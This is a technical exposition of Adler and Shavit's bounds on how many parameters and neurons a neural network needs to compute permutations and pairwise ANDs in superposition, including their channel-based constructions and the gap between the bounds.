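Allowing mistakes on a quarter of the inputs thus saves between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the bits. The direct count also applies to almost all permutations, instead of almost all members of a chosen subset, and it doesn't require ε to be below ½. Adler and Shavit need this condition because their argument asks Bob to identify one function, which is impossible when T makes too many mistakes. A parameter string can still carry a lot of information about f without identifying it.

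### Choosing the tests for 2-AND

For Neural Permutation, the obvious tests are the inputs with one active feature. The analogous tests for 2-AND, all inputs with two active features, would make the bound fail. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 such inputs, and if the task is to compute 1,000 ANDs, only 1,000 of those inputs should turn on any output. A network that always outputs 0 needs no parameters and would be correct on 99.8 per cent of the tests.

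Adler and Shavit avoid this by fixing a set of m′ pairs and testing only m′ inputs, each of which turns on the two features of one pair and leaves all the others off. Exactly one output should then be 1, so the always-zero network fails every test. The position of that output depends on the order of the list, and each order defines a permutation by matching the m′ tests one to one with the m′ output positions. Everything proved for Neural Permutation therefore carries over, and 2-AND needs Ω(m′ log m′) bits for any fixed ε below ½.

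We count a test as passed only if all m′ outputs are right. This is necessary because the always-zero network gets every output right except one, so it would again do very well if we scored each output separately.

Shi and colleagues stress that the theorem's allowance for errors applies to the m′ chosen inputs, not to all inputs with two features on. In the example with 1,000 ANDs, failing on 10 per cent of the chosen inputs means 100 mistakes, which is only 0.02 per cent of the 499,500 two-feature inputs. A network could therefore be right on 99.9 per cent of all two-feature inputs without the bound applying to it. The two error rates get closer as m′ approaches the number of possible pairs, because the chosen inputs then include most of the two-feature inputs.

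Fixing the set of pairs also means that the proof counts only their possible orders, although tasks can differ in which pairs they contain. Suppose a network with 10,000 input features has to compute any ordered list of a million ANDs without errors. Counting both the pairs and their order raises the bound from 18.49 million to 25.56 million bits. The growth rate stays the same because we can drop any input feature that appears in no pair, which leaves at most 2m′ features and fewer than 2m′² possible pairs. Specifying each pair then takes at most 2 log₂ m′ + 1 bits, so the total is still O(m′ log m′).

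### If the outputs may come in any order

If the order doesn't matter, all m′! orders of a list count as one task, and only the choice of m′ pairs from the m(m−1)/2 possible ones is left. Without errors, the parameters then need

log₂ C(m(m−1)/2, m′) ≥ m′ log₂[m(m−1)/(2m′)] bits.

The bound now depends on how many pairs there are to choose from. For a million ANDs of pairs drawn from 10,000 features, it is 7.07 million bits. With 1,415 features there are only 1,000,405 pairs, so we can specify the million by listing the 405 we leave out, which takes about 5,100 bits. If the task includes every pair, there is no choice to specify and the bound is 0. Adler and Shavit obtain Ω(m′ log m) bits if m′ is smaller than the number of pairs by at least a factor of some fixed power of m, and Ω(m′) bits if it is smaller by a constant factor.

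The paper's definition of a correct answer is lenient here because only the collection of output values has to be right. In effect, the network has to produce the right number of ones. Bob can still discover which pairs the task contains by turning on one pair at a time and checking whether any output comes on.

With permanent mistakes, Adler and Shavit prove a bound of Ω(m′) bits. It holds for any constant ε below ⅛, provided m′ is at most half the number of possible pairs. The proof goes as follows:

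1. Fix 2m′ pairs, and use as tests the 2m′ inputs that each turn on one of these pairs.
2. Let each task contain exactly m′ of the pairs. Describe it by a string of 2m′ bits, with a 1 for every pair it contains. A test should produce a single 1 if its pair is in the task and no ones otherwise, so two tasks differ on exactly those tests where their strings differ.
3. Select a large set of strings in which any two differ in at least m′/2 places. That is a quarter of the tests, which is more than 2ε, so Bob can again recover the task by finding the nearest one.

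The last step uses the Gilbert–Varshamov bound for ordinary binary codes, which guarantees at least e^(m′/8) strings. This gives about 0.18 bits per AND, or 180,000 bits for a million ANDs.

The proof has a gap here. The Gilbert–Varshamov bound starts from all 2^(2m′) strings, most of which don't contain exactly m′ ones, so some of the selected strings may describe tasks with too many or too few ANDs. Running the greedy selection only on strings with exactly m′ ones closes the gap. The number of such strings, C(2m′, m′), is the largest of the 2m′ + 1 binomial coefficients that add up to 2^(2m′), so it is at least 2^(2m′)/(2m′ + 1). Each selected string still rules out no more strings than before. The change therefore lowers the bound by at most log₂(2m′ + 1) bits, which is about 21 for a million ANDs, so the bound is still Ω(m′).

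The direct count improves this result too. One parameter string can work only for tasks whose bit strings differ from T's answers in at most 2εm′ places. At ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1.06 million bits for a million ANDs, and it remains Ω(m′) for every fixed ε below ½. These tests can't give a bound for ε of ½ or more, because a network that always outputs zero passes exactly half of them.

The bound is still missing the factor of log m′. In the error-free case, this factor appears when each AND is chosen from very many possible pairs. With that many pairs, tests of this kind would have to cover far more than 2m′ of them, and most wouldn't be in the task. The correct output for most tests would be all zeros, so a network that always outputs zero would pass nearly all of them.

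## How many neurons do those parameters imply?

A network that can output a million features in any order needs at least 18.49 million bits of parameters. If it has two layers and stores each parameter in 8 bits, each layer needs at least 1,075 neurons. This is far fewer than a million because the number of weights in a layer grows as the square of its width.

### From bits to width

Suppose the encoded input has n numbers and the network has L layers of n neurons, each connected to every neuron in the layer before. Each layer then has n² weights and n biases. At b bits per parameter, the whole network holds L·b·(n² + n) bits, and these must be enough to specify any of the m′! orders:

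L·b·(n² + n) ≥ log₂(m′!).

The right side is Θ(m′ log m′). On the left, the biases hardly matter in a wide layer, so

n = Ω(√(m′ log m′ / (L·b))).

Adler and Shavit treat L and b as constants, which gives n = Ω(√(m′ log m′)).

The neuron count scales as the square root of the parameter count because each neuron in a layer of width n has about n incoming weights. In a layer of 1,075 neurons, the weights into one neuron hold 8,600 bits, enough to record the positions of about 465 outputs. If the weights were fixed and only the biases could change from task to task, each neuron would contribute just 8 bits, and two layers would need 1.16 million neurons each, more than one per output.

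The table gives the minimum widths for two depths, both with 8 bits per parameter. These widths come only from counting bits, so a working network may need more.

| Outputs | Bits needed | Width with 2 layers | Neurons in 2 layers | Width with 32 layers | Neurons in 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 118,458 | 86 | 172 | 22 | 704 |
| 1 million | 18.49 million | 1,075 | 2,150 | 269 | 8,608 |
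| 1 billion | 28.45 billion | 42,171 | 84,342 | 10,543 | 337,376 |

We can also turn the bound around and ask how many outputs a given width allows. Since log₂(m′!) is at least m′(log₂ m′ − 1.44), each output costs at least log₂ m′ − 1.44 bits. In superposition m′ is larger than n, so this is more than log₂ n − 1.44 bits. Dividing the network's bits by this cost gives, for constant L and b,

m′ = O(n²/log n).

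Two layers of 1,000 neurons with 8-bit parameters can handle at most about 875,000 outputs. Doubling the width to 2,000 raises the limit to about 3.18 million, a little less than four times as many.

Allowing mistakes reduces the width less than it reduces the number of bits, again because the width depends on the square root of that number. For a million outputs and two layers, a network that may fail 10 per cent of the tests still needs 1,016 neurons per layer, and one that may fail 40 per cent needs 816. If the outputs can be in any order, computing a million ANDs of pairs drawn from 10,000 features without error takes about 665 neurons per layer.

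All these figures assume that every task uses the same input encoding and the same readouts. They don't apply to a setting like the one in *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which counts only the width of the stored vector and gives each AND its own readout unit.

### Deeper networks

The parameters can be in any layer, so a deeper network can be narrower. The minimum width n falls as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, so the minimum total number of neurons, L·n, rises as √L. For example, going from 2 layers to 32 divides the minimum width by about 4 and multiplies the minimum total by about 4.

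No other arrangement of layers avoids the square root for the total, as long as b is constant. Suppose a network has U neurons, counting the numbers in the encoded input as neurons too. Its layers may have different widths, and connections may skip layers. Signals only travel forwards, so each pair of neurons has at most one connection. There are U(U−1)/2 pairs and at most U biases, which gives

b·U(U+1)/2 ≥ log₂(m′!), so U = Ω(√(m′ log m′)).

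With a million outputs and 8-bit parameters, U is at least 2,150 at any depth. (The two-layer network in the table has 3,225 neurons by this count, because its input adds another 1,075.)

One layer can be narrower than the table allows if its neighbours are wider. For example, the input and output layers could have 500 neurons each if a single hidden layer between them had about 2,310. In this case, the bits limit the product of the two widths.

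Depth helps only if the layers have different weights. A network that applies the same matrix 32 times has only as many parameters as one layer, so it needs at least 1,520 neurons per layer for a million outputs, compared with 269 for 32 layers with different weights.

### Hiding bits in precise weights

A weight with 4,000 bits can hold as much information as 500 weights with 8 bits each, so a network with more bits per weight can need fewer weights. To memorise Q examples, a network must give each of Q inputs its prescribed label, whatever the labels are. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, constructed networks that do this with only 12 neurons per layer, provided the inputs aren't too close together. Ignoring logarithms, these networks have about √Q layers and about √Q bits per weight, so they have about √Q parameters but still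 about Q bits in total.

The construction has three stages:

1. Map every example to a point on a line, with any two points at least 2 apart. Rounding down then gives each example a different whole number, which serves as its address.
2. Sort the examples and divide them into about √Q groups of about √Q examples each. For each group, write all the addresses one after another as the binary digits of one very long number, and all the labels as the digits of another. Store both numbers in the network's weights.
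3. For a given input, select the two numbers belonging to its group. Read off the addresses one at a time, comparing each with the input's own address. When they match, output the corresponding label.

The tests behind the lower bound are a memorisation problem of this kind, with m′ examples and the output positions as labels, except that every example must have a different label. So if depth and precision may both grow with m′, layers of 12 neurons are enough to pass every test. A fixed encoder would turn each test input into a number, and a fixed readout would turn the network's answer into an output position. For a million outputs, ignoring constant factors, the network would have about 4,500 layers and about 4,500 bits per weight. Vardi and colleagues acknowledge that such precision makes a network hard to implement on real machines.

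They also prove that the precision is unavoidable. With b bits per weight, memorising Q examples takes Q/b parameters, up to logarithmic factors, for any b up to √Q. Precision beyond √Q bits doesn't reduce the number of parameters further.

High precision is of little use without depth, because a network needs many layers to read the digits. A ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces, with at most (n+1)^L pieces for L layers of n neurons. As you count upwards in whole numbers, the last binary digit alternates between 0 and 1, so reading it for every number of up to d binary digits takes about 2^d pieces. Two layers of 1,075 neurons can produce at most about 1.16 million pieces, so they can only do this for numbers of up to 20 digits. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues,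 2017) proves a similar limit for ReLU networks of any shape, where d is O(L log(P/L)) for P parameters in L layers.

What if the weights have unlimited precision? Counting parameter strings no longer works, because there are infinitely many of them. But we can count behaviours instead. Bartlett and colleagues limit the number of different patterns of yes-or-no answers that a ReLU network can give on a fixed set of inputs as its parameters vary. We can extend their count from one output to m′ fixed readouts, each a weighted sum with a threshold. For m′ test inputs and L layers of width n, with neither L nor n larger than m′, the logarithm of the number of patterns is O(L²n² log m′). Neural Permutation requires m′! different patterns, so

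m′ log m′ = O(L²n² log m′), and therefore L·n = Ω(√m′).

With a fixed number of layers, unlimited precision thus weakens the width bound by only a factor of √(log m′). *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) proves the corresponding result for memorisation. If there are about as many possible labels as examples, width times depth must be at least on the order of √Q at any precision. These arguments rely on the activation function being piecewise linear, but the bit-counting argument does not.

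The total number of neurons can fall below the square root of the number of bits if the weights are very precise and the layers have unequal widths. Two wide layers with about U neurons between them can have on the order of U² weights, each with U digits. A long, narrow part of the network, also with about U neurons, can read the digits. This design holds on the order of U³ bits, so the number of neurons only has to grow as the cube root of the number of bits. A ReLU network can't do better, because Bartlett and colleagues prove that the number of yes-or-no labels it can memorise is at most on the order of its number of parameters times its number of neurons.

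Memorisation is a poor way to compute ANDs, however, because the network has to memorise every input it might receive. With 10,000 features, there are about 50 million possible inputs if at most two features are on, and about 8 × 10¹⁷ if at most five are. Adler and Shavit estimate that memorisation takes about m^(v/2) neurons and as many layers, up to logarithmic factors.

Their own networks don't need high-precision parameters. Stored as ordinary numbers, the parameters take O(log log m′) bits each. A compressed format reduces the average to O(1) bits, but the network has to unpack it as it runs. Even without compression, the number of bits grows very slowly, since log₂ log₂ m′ is 4.3 for a million outputs and 4.9 for a billion.

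### Sparse connections

The square root also depends on every neuron having about n incoming weights. Suppose each neuron has only c of them. If the connections can differ from task to task, the parameters also have to specify where each one comes from, which takes log₂ n bits. (In a similar count, Vardi and colleagues allow bits for the neurons at both ends.) Ignoring the biases, the condition becomes

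L·n·c·(b + log₂ n) ≥ log₂(m′!).

Apart from the logarithm, the number of neurons now appears only once on the left. If L, b and c are constants, the logarithms on the two sides cancel and n = Ω(m′), so superposition can save at most a constant factor. If the pattern of connections is the same for every task, it provides no information about the task, so n = Ω(m′ log m′).

With 100 connections per neuron, two layers and 8-bit weights, a million outputs need about 4,570 neurons per layer if the pattern of connections can vary and about 11,400 if it can't. A fully connected network needs at least 1,075. Removing connections can reduce the number of parameters in a network that has more than it needs, but close to the minimum, a network with fewer connections per neuron needs more neurons.

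### The gap between storing and computing

Adler and Shavit call the gap between O(log m′) neurons for storing and Ω(√(m′ log m′)) for computing exponential, because √m′ = 2^(½ log₂ m′). Doubling a layer's width squares the number of features it can store, but raises the limit on the number it can compute at most about fourfold.

The gap between storing and computing doesn't appear for small m′. If at most two features are on, the random directions described earlier can store 10,000 features in about 590 neurons, a million in about 885 and a billion in about 1,330. For computing with two 8-bit layers, the corresponding lower bounds on width are 86, 1,075 and 42,171. The first bound can be smaller than the storage width because 590 neurons are certainly enough for storage, while 86 may be too few for computing.

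The two growth rates also measure different things. To store a state, the activations only need to record which features are on, which takes 39 bits if there are a million features and at most two are on. Specifying one ordering of those million features takes 18.49 million bits. As Shi and colleagues point out, outputs can have a short representation even when the function that produces them has no short description.

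Copying features (the identity map) uses the same matrix every time, so it needs no task-specific bits, and the layers can be as narrow as storage allows. But a two-layer network that can carry out every permutation of a billion features needs at least 42,171 neurons per layer, more than 30 times the storage width.

The extra neurons are needed to allow a choice of permutation. If we need only one permutation, known in advance, we can copy the activations and relabel the readouts, so that, for example, the readout for feature 3 becomes the readout for feature 7. This takes no more neurons than storing the features.

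Cyclic shifts show that even a large family of permutations can be cheap. A cyclic shift moves every feature the same number of places down the list, and features that pass the end return to the start. There are only m′ shifts, so choosing one of a billion takes just 30 bits. The following design can carry out all of them:

1. Divide the neurons into pairs, and treat the two activations in each pair as an arrow in the plane.
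2. For each pair, choose a random whole-number multiple of 360/m′ degrees. Build the feature directions so that moving from one feature to the next turns that pair's arrow by the chosen angle. By Hoeffding's inequality, these directions overlap about as little as coin-flip directions.
3. To shift the features by s places, turn each arrow by s times its angle. A single matrix can do this exactly, apart from rounding.

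About 1,330 neurons are enough for a billion features with at most two on, the same number as for storage. Every feature moves, but the weights only have to specify one number, s.

So the gap applies to a network that must be able to perform any task in the family, but it doesn't mean that each computed feature needs more neurons than a stored one. The gap also requires both the inputs and the outputs to be in superposition. If each input feature has its own neuron, the matrix that compresses the features into n neurons has a separate column for each feature, and rearranging the columns puts the features in any order without widening the compressed layer. That matrix has n·m′ entries, which is enough to specify any order once n reaches about log₂ m′ / b. When the inputs are already compressed, the matrix between the two layers has only n² entries.

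## How can a network compute m′ features with about √m′ neurons?

Adler and Shavit build each n × n weight matrix as a product of much larger matrices. One matrix approximately recovers the separate features from the shared neurons, and another packs them back into shared neurons in a new arrangement. The running network uses only the product, so it doesn't need a neuron for each feature. The basic construction assumes that at most two inputs are on.

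### Packing and unpacking features

The construction gives every feature a random set of s neurons, where s is proportional to log m. A feature that is on adds 1 to each neuron in its set. We can write this as x = Cy, where y is the list of m feature values and x is the list of n activations. The compression matrix C has a 1 wherever a neuron belongs to a feature's set and a 0 everywhere else. (Adler and Shavit choose each entry of C independently, so their sets vary a little in size. The arithmetic is simpler if we treat every set as having exactly s neurons.)

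To read a feature, we average the activations of its s neurons. If the feature is active, each of these activations is at least 1, so the reading is at least 1. If it is inactive, the reading is small unless many of its neurons also belong to active features. Two random sets of s neurons, drawn from n in total, share s²/n neurons on average. With n = 100,000 and s = 40, this is 0.016, so most pairs of features share no neurons. An inactive feature that shares one neuron with one active feature has a reading of 1/40.

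The decompression matrix D computes all m averages at once. The product DC therefore has 1s on its diagonal and small numbers elsewhere, so DCy is close to y.

The network also needs a way to clean up activations that are close to 0 or 1. Two ReLUs in a row are enough. For an activation z, compute

u = ReLU(z − ¼), and then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2u).

The result is 0 for z up to ¼, rises linearly to 1 at z = ¾, and stays at 1 for larger z. We call this step the ramp. If two active features share a neuron, the ramp also reduces the 2 in that neuron to 1, so a cleaned layer is a Bloom filter.

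The network can apply the ramp to its n neurons but not to the m readings, because that would take a ReLU for every feature. It has to pack the readings, with their errors, into the next layer before applying the ramp, and the errors add up there. The layer must be wide enough to keep these sums below ¼.

### Reordering the features

For Neural Permutation, let Π be the m × m matrix that puts the features in the required order. The network has to turn Cy into CΠy. Adler and Shavit use the weight matrix

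T = CΠD.

In the product T = CΠD, the m × n matrix D unpacks the features, the m × m matrix Π reorders them, and the n × m matrix C packs them again, so T is n × n. There is no ReLU between the matrices, so whoever builds the network can multiply them once in advance.

If e stands for the errors in the readings, then DCy = y + e, and the new layer holds

TCy = CΠy + CΠe.

The first term is the right answer and the second is noise. We can estimate the noise in a neuron that should hold 0 when two features are on:

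1. The set of an inactive feature shares about s²/n neurons with the set of each active one. Dividing by s and counting both active features gives an average error of 2s/n in each reading.
2. Each neuron in the new layer belongs to the sets of about ms/n features, so it adds up that many errors.
3. The average noise is therefore (ms/n) × (2s/n) = 2ms²/n².

Since s is proportional to log m, the average noise is O(m log²m / n²). Keeping it below a small constant requires n = Θ(√m log m). For example, the average noise is 0.02 when n = 10s√m.

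The noise must stay below ¼ in every neuron and for every pair of active features, not just on average. This is why s has to grow with log m. Each accidental overlap adds 1/s of noise, so the noise in a neuron exceeds ¼ only if there are more than s/4 overlaps. The chance of that many overlaps falls exponentially as s grows, while the number of combinations of a neuron and a feature pair grows only as a power of m. Adler and Shavit use Chernoff bounds, which limit how far a sum of independent random numbers strays above its average, to show that a random choice of sets works with high probability.

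The constants matter at realistic sizes. Suppose there are a million features and each neuron belongs to equally many sets. If we treat overlaps as independent, the ¼ limit leads to a width of roughly 900,000, which is almost as many neurons as features. But the noise in this construction is never negative, so a neuron that should hold 1 never falls below 1. A steeper ramp, from 0.9 to 1, is therefore safe and reduces the width to roughly 130,000.

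### ANDs that use each input once

The simplest version of 2-AND uses each input in at most one AND. Here the two inputs of an AND share one random set of s neurons, which Adler and Shavit call an output channel. The network works as follows:

1. Unpack the inputs with a decompression matrix D₀.
2. Use a matrix C₀ to add both inputs of each AND to every neuron in its channel. Apply a bias of −1 and a ReLU, so that each neuron in the channel works like the one-neuron AND described earlier.
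3. Use a matrix D₁ to average the neurons in each channel, which gives one reading per AND.
4. Assign each AND a new random set of neurons and pack the readings into these sets with a matrix C₁′. Clean up the result with the ramp.

If x₀ is the packed input, the packed output before the ramp is

C₁′D₁ ReLU(C₀D₀x₀ − 1).

The products C₀D₀ and C₁′D₁ are both n × n, so the builder can again multiply the large matrices in advance.

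The network needs averaging and repacking because channels overlap. Suppose two ANDs share a neuron, and one input of each is on. The shared neuron receives 1 from each input and outputs 1 after the ReLU, as it would if one of the ANDs were true, so thresholding that neuron can't separate the two cases. But it is one of s neurons in each channel, so it adds only 1/s to the channel's average, whereas a true AND has an average of 1.

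We can trace this by hand with nine neurons in a grid:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

The channels are the three rows, three columns and six diagonals, including those that wrap around the edges, such as {2, 6, 7}. This gives 12 channels of three neurons, and any two share at most one neuron. We can therefore assign one channel to each of 12 ANDs, which together take 24 inputs. To keep the example short, we leave the 24 inputs unpacked and use each AND's channel as its output set too.

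Let a and b be the inputs for channel {1, 2, 3}, c and d those for {1, 4, 7}, and e and f those for {4, 5, 6}. If a and b are on, neurons 1, 2 and 3 hold 1 after the first ReLU. Channel {1, 2, 3} then averages 1, and every channel that crosses it averages ⅓. Neuron 1 belongs to {1, 2, 3} and to three crossing channels, so repacking gives it 1 + ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓ = 2. Neuron 4 belongs to three crossing channels and to {4, 5, 6}, which averages 0, so it gets 1.

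| Inputs on | After the first ReLU | After averaging and repacking | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 |
| a and b | 1 in neurons 1, 2 and 3 | 2 in neurons 1, 2 and 3, and 1 elsewhere | 1 in neurons 1, 2 and 3 |
| a and c | 1 in neuron 1 | 4/3 in neuron 1, and ⅓ elsewhere | all 0 |
| a and e | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 |

Noise is large in such a small network, so the last step replaces the usual ramp with ReLU(1.5z − 2), which maps 2 to 1 and anything up to 4/3 to 0. Every other input with one or two features on behaves like one of these rows, so nine neurons compute all 12 ANDs exactly.

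The averaging and repacking combine into one 9 × 9 matrix with 4/3 on the diagonal and ⅓ everywhere else, so the 12 averages do not appear separately in the weights. With the factor of 1.5 included, each second-layer neuron has a weight of 2 from the matching first-layer neuron, ½ from each of the other eight, and a bias of −2.

### Two kinds of noise

In a full-sized network the inputs are packed too, and unpacking them adds noise. Adler and Shavit say that the first ReLU removes this noise, but a bias of exactly −1 doesn't always do so. If a neuron receives 1 from an active input and 0.1 of noise, it outputs 0.1 instead of 0. Applying the ramp here as well solves the problem, and the construction allows this for any packed result.

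Accidental coincidences are the other kind. Suppose q neurons hold 1 by coincidence after the first ReLU. Each output neuron belongs to about m′s/n output sets. The channel of each such output contains about qs/n of the coincidental neurons, and each contributes 1/s to its average. The total noise in an output neuron is therefore about

(m′s/n) × (qs/n) × (1/s) = qm′s/n².

If n is a constant multiple of s√m′, this is proportional to q/s, so the network can tolerate a number of coincidences proportional to s, which is O(log m′). If every input is used only once, two active inputs coincide in about s²/n neurons on average, far below this limit.

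### When inputs are used many times

Adler and Shavit call the number of outputs that depend on an input its feature influence. An input with influence t belongs to t output channels and so reaches about ts neurons. Two active inputs with this influence coincide in about t²s²/n neurons. With n proportional to s√m′, this is proportional to t²s/√m′. It stays within the limit of order s only if t is at most on the order of

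m′^(1/4).

For a million ANDs, this is about 32. An input that appears in 1,000 of them would connect to a fixed fraction of the layer's neurons, and two such inputs would overlap on a fixed fraction of the layer.

Heavily used inputs need a different design. In their 2024 notes, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni had given each input a random set of neurons, chosen regardless of which ANDs it appears in. Adler and Shavit call these sets input channels. If each contains a fraction m′^(−1/4) of the layer, any two share about n/√m′ neurons, a number proportional to log m′. These shared neurons serve as the channel for the AND of the two inputs. Every pair of inputs automatically has such a channel, and D₁ averages only those the task needs.

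The number of inputs, m, is now the limit rather than their influence, because an input's set doesn't get larger when the input appears in more ANDs. Each neuron belongs to about m/m′^(1/4) of these large sets and adds up the unpacking errors of their inputs. The total error is proportional to m/m′^(3/4), so m can be at most on the order of m′^(3/4).

This condition holds if every input appears in more than m′^(1/4) ANDs. Each AND has two inputs, so fewer than 2m′^(3/4) inputs can appear that often. With a million ANDs, for instance, at most 62,500 inputs can appear in 32 or more. Output channels therefore stop working at about the influence where input channels start to work. Input channels work for the universal AND, since each of its inputs has an influence of m − 1, or about 1.4√m′.

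### Mixed cases

A task can contain both kinds of input. Adler and Shavit call an input light if its influence is at most m′^(1/4) and heavy otherwise. They divide the ANDs into groups according to their inputs and use separate neurons for each group, which increases the width only by a constant factor. If an input appears in several groups, the previous layer packs a separate copy for each group.

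ANDs of two light inputs use output channels, and ANDs of two heavy inputs use input channels. An AND of a light and a heavy input combines the two. The heavy input has an input channel containing a fraction m′^(−1/4) of the layer, and its light partner uses a random fraction m′^(−1/4) of the neurons in that channel. The two inputs again share about n/√m′ neurons, and the light input uses no other neurons in the layer unless it has other heavy partners.

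This design fails if one heavy input has too many light partners, because they all share the same channel and their unpacking errors add up there. In the extreme case where one input appears in all m′ ANDs, the noise in its channel grows roughly as m′^(1/4).

Adler and Shavit therefore use another method for super-heavy inputs, which appear in more than √m′ ANDs. There are fewer than 2√m′ of these, so the layer has room to give each one its own neurons in the packed input, which eliminates their unpacking errors. To compute the ANDs, each super-heavy input uses a fraction 1/γ of the layer's neurons and each light input uses a fraction 2γ/√m′, where γ is a constant. A super-heavy input and a light input therefore share about 2n/√m′ neurons.

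The table gives the approximate sets for a million ANDs.

| Inputs of the AND | Neurons used by the more heavily used input | Neurons used by the other input |
|---|---|---|
| Both in at most 31 ANDs | The channels of all its ANDs | The channels of all its ANDs |
| Both in at least 32 | 1 in 32 of all neurons | 1 in 32 of all neurons |
| One in at most 31, the other in 32 to 1,000 | 1 in 32 of all neurons | 1 in 32 of the neurons used by each heavy partner |
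| One in at most 31, the other in more than 1,000 | 1 in γ of all neurons | 2γ in 1,000 of all neurons |

The boundary at √m′ is less strict than the one at m′^(1/4). Crowding in a heavy input's channel becomes serious only when the input has around m′^(3/4) light partners, or about 32,000 for a million ANDs. A somewhat higher boundary would also work, since it would leave fewer super-heavy inputs to accommodate.

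### Detecting two super-heavy inputs

If two super-heavy inputs are on, their sets share about n/γ² neurons, far more than averaging can remove, so many ANDs in this group would wrongly come out as true. Adler and Shavit prevent this with one extra neuron, with weight 1 from every super-heavy input and a bias of −1. Its output is 1 if two super-heavy inputs are on and 0 otherwise. When it is on, it subtracts a large number from every reading in the group, so the next ReLU sets all the group's outputs to 0.

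In this case, every AND in the group should be zero, because each has one light input and both active inputs are super-heavy. If the task includes the AND of the two super-heavy inputs, the group for two heavy inputs computes it in separate neurons. The detector never turns on by mistake, because each super-heavy input has its own neurons in the packed input and so doesn't pick up noise.

With all four groups, O(√m′ log m′) neurons per layer are enough for any 2-AND task, whatever the influences of its inputs. This is within a factor of order √(log m′) of the lower bound.

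High influence is less of a problem for AND than for OR. With two inputs on, at most one of the m′ pairwise ANDs is true, even if both inputs appear in thousands of them. But an input that appears in 1,000 ORs turns on all 1,000 by itself, so the outputs are no longer sparse. Adler and Shavit note that superposition doesn't help with pairwise ORs if one input has too much influence.

They think the case with only light inputs is the most realistic for trained networks. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) report finding output channels in small trained networks.

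### Chaining layers

The ramp makes every output neuron exactly 0 or 1, so no noise carries over to the next computation. The outputs are packed in random sets like the original inputs, which the next decompression matrix can use. The network can therefore do any number of computations in a row.

The network uses randomness only during construction. For each computation, the builder can test every input with one or two features on and draw new random sets if any test fails. A million features require about 500 billion tests, but once they all pass, the network is correct on every permitted input, so chaining many computations together doesn't increase the chance of failure.

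The outputs of each computation must still be sparse enough to serve as inputs to the next. With two inputs on, at most one AND is true, so a second round of pairwise ANDs always returns 0. Longer chains of ANDs need more active inputs, but v active inputs can make up to v(v−1)/2 ANDs true. Four active inputs can turn on six outputs, which can turn on 15 in the next round. The construction removes noise but doesn't prevent this growth, so the task has to keep the number of active features low.

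### Why the weights need few bits

In the matrix for Neural Permutation, the weight from neuron i to neuron j is 1/s times the number of features whose old set contains i and whose new set contains j. This number averages ms²/n², which is a constant when n is proportional to s√m, so it is very small for most pairs of neurons.

Since the factor 1/s is the same for every weight, we only need to store the counts. (When the sets vary in size, Adler and Shavit replace the different factors with one representative value.) We can write a count of 0 as 0, a count of 1 as 10, a count of 2 as 110, and so on. A count of r takes r + 1 bits, so counts that average 1 take an average of two bits each. The matrices for 2-AND contain similar counts, with a small change for mixed ANDs. The whole network therefore takes O(n²) bits, which is O(m′ log²m′).

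### More than two active inputs

Most of the construction works for any fixed number of active inputs, but the detector for super-heavy inputs does not. If two super-heavy inputs and a light one are on, an AND of the light input and a super-heavy input may be true, but the detector would wrongly set it to 0.

To fix this, Adler and Shavit make many copies of the network, arranged in pairs. In each pair, a coin flip assigns each input to one copy or the other. A copy computes only the ANDs whose two inputs are both assigned to it. If more than two of a copy's inputs are on, another detector sets all of that copy's outputs to 0. The network then adds up the results from all the copies and caps each total at 1.

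This works if, for any two active inputs, some copy contains both of them and none of the other active inputs. With v inputs on, a given pair of copies achieves this with probability 1/2^(v−1). The coin flips must succeed for every possible set of v inputs and every two inputs in that set, which takes

O(v · 2^v · log m)

copies. The number of neurons grows by the same factor, so the network can remain in superposition only while v is O(log m′).

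For a million inputs, the calculation gives 284 copies for v = 3 and 2,064 for v = 5. Each copy computes about a quarter of the ANDs. For a million ANDs and v = 5, each copy would therefore need at least √250,000 = 500 neurons, even without the logarithmic factor. All the copies together would need more than a million neurons, which is more than using one neuron per AND. The extension shows how the width grows when m′ is very large, but it isn't an efficient design at this size.

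### ANDs of more than two inputs

A network can compute an AND of k inputs using a tree of pairwise ANDs. For eight inputs, the first round computes four pairwise ANDs, the second combines these into two, and the third combines those two into the final output. The network does each round for all its outputs at once, so the depth increases by a factor of about log₂ k.

A k-input AND can be true only if at least k inputs are on, so v must be at least k and the network already needs the copies described above. Adler and Shavit place the first round of each tree in those copies and do the same for the later rounds. Each round has half as many ANDs as the one before, so all the rounds together have less than twice as many as the first. By their analysis, the width then grows at the same rate as for pairwise ANDs with v active inputs. Since v can be at most O(log m′), k can also be at most O(log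 m′).

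## How far apart are the lower bound and the best constructions?

When at most two inputs are active, a network for Neural Permutation or 2-AND needs Ω(√(m′ log m′)) neurons per layer, and O(√m′ · log m′) are enough, so the bounds differ by a factor of √(log m′). The corresponding bounds in parameter bits are m′ log m′ and m′ log² m′, which differ by a factor of log m′.

Adler and Shavit's upper bound is √m′ · log m′ neurons, with the logarithm outside the root. It is easy to misread as √(m′ log m′), which would equal the lower bound and leave no gap. The logarithm is outside the root in their theorems and in the abstracts of the September 2024 version, the latest revision, and the 2026 conference version. The parameter count in all three abstracts, m′ log² m′, confirms this reading because it matches the number of weights in a layer of √m′ · log m′ neurons, whereas a layer of √(m′ log m′)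 neurons would have only m′ log m′ weights.

### The gap for a million outputs

For a million outputs, √(log₂ m′) is about 4.5 and log₂ m′ is about 20. For a billion, they are about 5.5 and 30. The hidden constants matter more than this slow growth. In the construction for Neural Permutation, only one weight matrix changes with the task. By the bit count, a single matrix with 8-bit entries needs at least 1,520 neurons per layer. Even with the steeper ramp, the construction needs roughly 130,000, about 86 times as many. The √(log₂ m′) term accounts for a factor of about 4.5 and the constants for the other 19. The matrix has about 17 billion entries, which take at least one bit each, although 18.49 million bits are enough to specify the permutation.

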